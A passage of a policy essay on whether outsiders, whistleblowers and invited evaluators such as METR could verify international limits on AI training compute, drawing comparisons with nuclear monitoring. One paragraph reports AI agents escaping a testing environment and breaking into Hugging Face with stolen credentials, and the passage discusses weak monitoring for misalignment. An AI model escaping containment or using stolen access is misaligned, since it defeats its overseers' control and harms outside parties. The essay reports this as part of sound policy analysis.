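where $f$ is the chip's top speed and $u$ is the fraction of that speed the software achieves. Take a 100-megawatt site with chips that need 1.4 kilowatts each, so that it holds about 70,000 of them. If each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the software achieves 40 per cent of that, a 90-day run gives about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

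Those figures fit Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. Chips in Nvidia's later GB200 systems do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the same precision and need roughly 2 kilowatts each. The site would hold only 50,000 of them, but in 90 days they would do about 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed, and the total, to nearly 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The roof and cooling units could look the same in every case, so an analyst who doesn't know which chips are inside could be wrong by a factor of almost four.

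Even an analyst who knew exactly which chips the site used would have only an upper limit on the training done there. With the newer chips and the same precision as before, the site could complete one run of 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations or 39 runs of 10<sup>25</sup>. It could also be used to serve customers for the 90 days, or be half empty because the chips arrived late. Training may draw power in a different pattern from serving customers, but a picture of the roof doesn't show that. A company could also split one run between several sites or rent chips elsewhere.

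Satellites become less useful as the legal limit gets lower. The table shows what a developer would need to reach each threshold in 90 days with the newer chips, again at 40 per cent of top speed. It assumes 72 chips per rack, as in Nvidia's standard design.

| Operations | Chips needed | Power | What the developer has to house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | About 13,000 | 26 MW | About 180 racks, with cooling that a satellite could see |
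| 10<sup>25</sup> | About 1,300 | 2.6 MW | About 18 racks, which fit in one room |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | About 130 | 0.26 MW | Two racks |

Hiding is even easier for a developer willing to train for a year, who could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations with about 3,200 chips and 6 megawatts of power. So Epoch's methods could help monitor a limit near the largest current training runs, but they could not detect a breach of the draft treaty's 10<sup>24</sup> limit. Scher and colleagues rely on tracking the chips themselves, with states doing most of the work.

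Outsiders have already revealed activity at a data centre that its neighbours didn't know about. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, published aerial thermal images of xAI's site in Memphis. They showed at least 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were running. The finding resembles the best ones from civilian nuclear monitoring, because anyone could compare the images with an official statement. The charity could also take it to the county health department, which was responsible for the turbines' air permits, but no comparable office was responsible for what xAI trained with the electricity.

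The public record on data centres is also lopsided in a different way from the nuclear one. American permits are often public, American companies describe their sites to investors, and Epoch's database began with sites in the United States. Under a US-China agreement, outside analysts might therefore scrutinise the American side more closely, at least at first. American negotiators could reasonably object, and might want China to publish comparable permits.

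### Would an AI engineer be a protected reporter?

Only insiders and people the company lets in can tell what the chips are doing. Rotblat's scheme would have required them to report violations and protected them when they did.

Current law gives AI workers partial protection for reporting violations but does not require them to report. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

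These laws would leave gaps if states agreed to a limit on training. Mordechai Vanunu was a technician, but a data-centre technician who noticed a forbidden run would probably fall outside California's special protection. The state's general law does protect any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities. A run over the limit might also pose no obvious danger when someone reports it, so the run itself would need to break domestic law for the report to be protected. Rotblat's clause was meant to ensure that it did, but breaking the voluntary Accord isn't against any law.

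A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how unclear the boundaries are. In July, a swarm of the company's AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

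ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the two sides' different explanations for the dismissals. OpenAI said, without giving further details, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

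The messages are private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an investigator a fuller picture. The case shows that an employee can lose a job over contact with an evaluator the employer invited, though not that OpenAI punished anyone for reporting a violation. METR is not on California's list of protected recipients. A rule that named accredited evaluators as lawful recipients and specified what employees may show them would remove much of the doubt about such contact.

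AI insiders face far milder penalties than those in the nuclear cases. Vanunu went to prison, while the three dismissed researchers posted their complaint online within days and have skills that other employers want. That ought to make AI insiders more willing to talk. But the researchers feared that communications about their dismissal had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. One well-publicised firing affects everyone in the company at once, so insiders' decisions to report are no more independent at an AI company than in a weapons programme.

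The number of insiders may also fall, which would weaken Melman's argument from the size of the workforce. If AI systems take over much of the work of training new ones, fewer people will understand what a given run is for.

### What invited outsiders can establish

METR has had a kind of access to Anthropic that no think tank has ever had to an enrichment plant. Its 2026 reviews of the company are the best evidence so far of how useful such access is.

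In a May review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it that the model wasn't capable enough to pose much risk.

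The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more limited and relied only on the company's internal report on whether its models might cause serious harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions.

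Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". It explained that some information about safety could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators would see this information but publish only their reasoned conclusions. But an AI treaty would probably limit computing power and training, so the public would have to take the evaluators' word on the central facts.

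The next assessment, in which METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, showed how much that matters. Its main findings, as given in White's letter, were that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic broadly agrees. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

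*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, reports that METR worked from records and interviews between 12 August and 29 October, that it did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. The evaluators would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

METR's access revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements that no satellite image or public document could have shown. According to Brinsa, the public version of an August report put the speed-up below a factor of 2, while the private version called it plausible that the company had passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models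 had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

However, other people can't repeat METR's work. The chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A reader is in much the same position as someone reading a think tank's account of the Iranian archive. METR did have the right to disclose where redactions mattered, and it is unclear whether the people Israel chose to read the archive had a similar right.

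IAEA inspectors also keep most of their evidence confidential, but a state with a safeguards agreement has a legal duty to admit them. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time without breaking any law. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may design the work to preserve it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for strong relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise. The exercise offered companies a "silent exit", so readers can't learn anything from a company's absence.

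The reviews cover only what one willing company showed, so they can't rule out another training run, and they provide no evidence about companies that refuse to take part. These cases would matter most for a treaty.

### The analysts' ties to the industry

METR accepts no money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading developers. But it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. A company could withdraw this access as easily as Planet could withdraw the free images it gives university researchers. METR's supporters include Longview Philanthropy, which also helps fund nuclear research. A small group of donors therefore supports part of both fields, and nuclear groups have already lost a large donor when MacArthur left.

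Epoch AI has had a more direct problem, because OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath test of hard mathematics problems and had access to most of them. In January 2025, Epoch admitted that it should have been more open about this. This doesn't make its data centre estimates wrong, since readers can check them against the images and permits, but it suggests that disclosure rules for AI analysts should cover contracts as well as grants.

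The experts often come from AI companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, used to work at OpenAI. Such experience, like that of former IAEA inspectors, is hard to get elsewhere. But the inspectors worked for an international agency, while an AI evaluator may be judging a former employer or its direct rival.

In its October announcement, Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It also names Accenture, a consulting firm that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models, as one of its evaluators. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers, which would remove the most obvious reason for an auditor to be lenient.

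### What new rules could change

The case for applying the nuclear model is strongest for large sites and the chips inside them. A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. States could require owners to register chips and declare where they are, much as the IAEA requires states to account for uranium. Outside analysts could then test these declarations. If a company declared 20,000 chips at a site with cooling for 100 megawatts, the chips would need only about 40 megawatts of that cooling. An inspector could ask whether the rest was spare capacity for next year or was cooling undeclared chips.

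States could also fix the lack of anyone to receive such a finding. An analyst who finds a suspicious building in Iran can hope that the IAEA will look at it. There is no international AI inspectorate, and the committee in London had no power to make Anthropic answer fully. A new body would need a legal right to demand records and enter sites. It would also need rules on third-party information from the start, since the IAEA's members were still arguing about theirs decades after safeguards began.

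Speed is harder to legislate for. METR's judgment on Anthropic's mid-July models appeared on 5 November, 113 days later, which is longer than the training run in the example above. The IAEA took far longer over Lavizan-Shian, but Iran could not copy that site, whereas a company may have trained a new model before an evaluator has finished with the last one. Rules could require developers to declare large runs in advance and give evaluators access during the runs. Outsiders using satellite images would still learn about a site's power but little about its current use.

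Some differences between nuclear and AI agreements would remain however the rules were written. The amount of uranium a bomb needs depends on physics and hardly changes, but AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. A fixed limit on training would therefore allow more capable models every year. Regulators could lower the limit to compensate, but each reduction would bring the smallest forbidden run closer in size to what the two racks in the table could carry out.

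The other difference is that a model can be copied while the original stays in place. Intact seals on a container of enriched uranium show an inspector that the material is still there, but sealing a trained model would not rule out copies elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single portable drive. An insider might report that someone had taken a copy, and a tightly guarded company might notice the transfer, but outside analysts would have almost no chance of finding it. An agreement that relied on those analysts would have to concentrate on the months of training, when the chips are drawing power.
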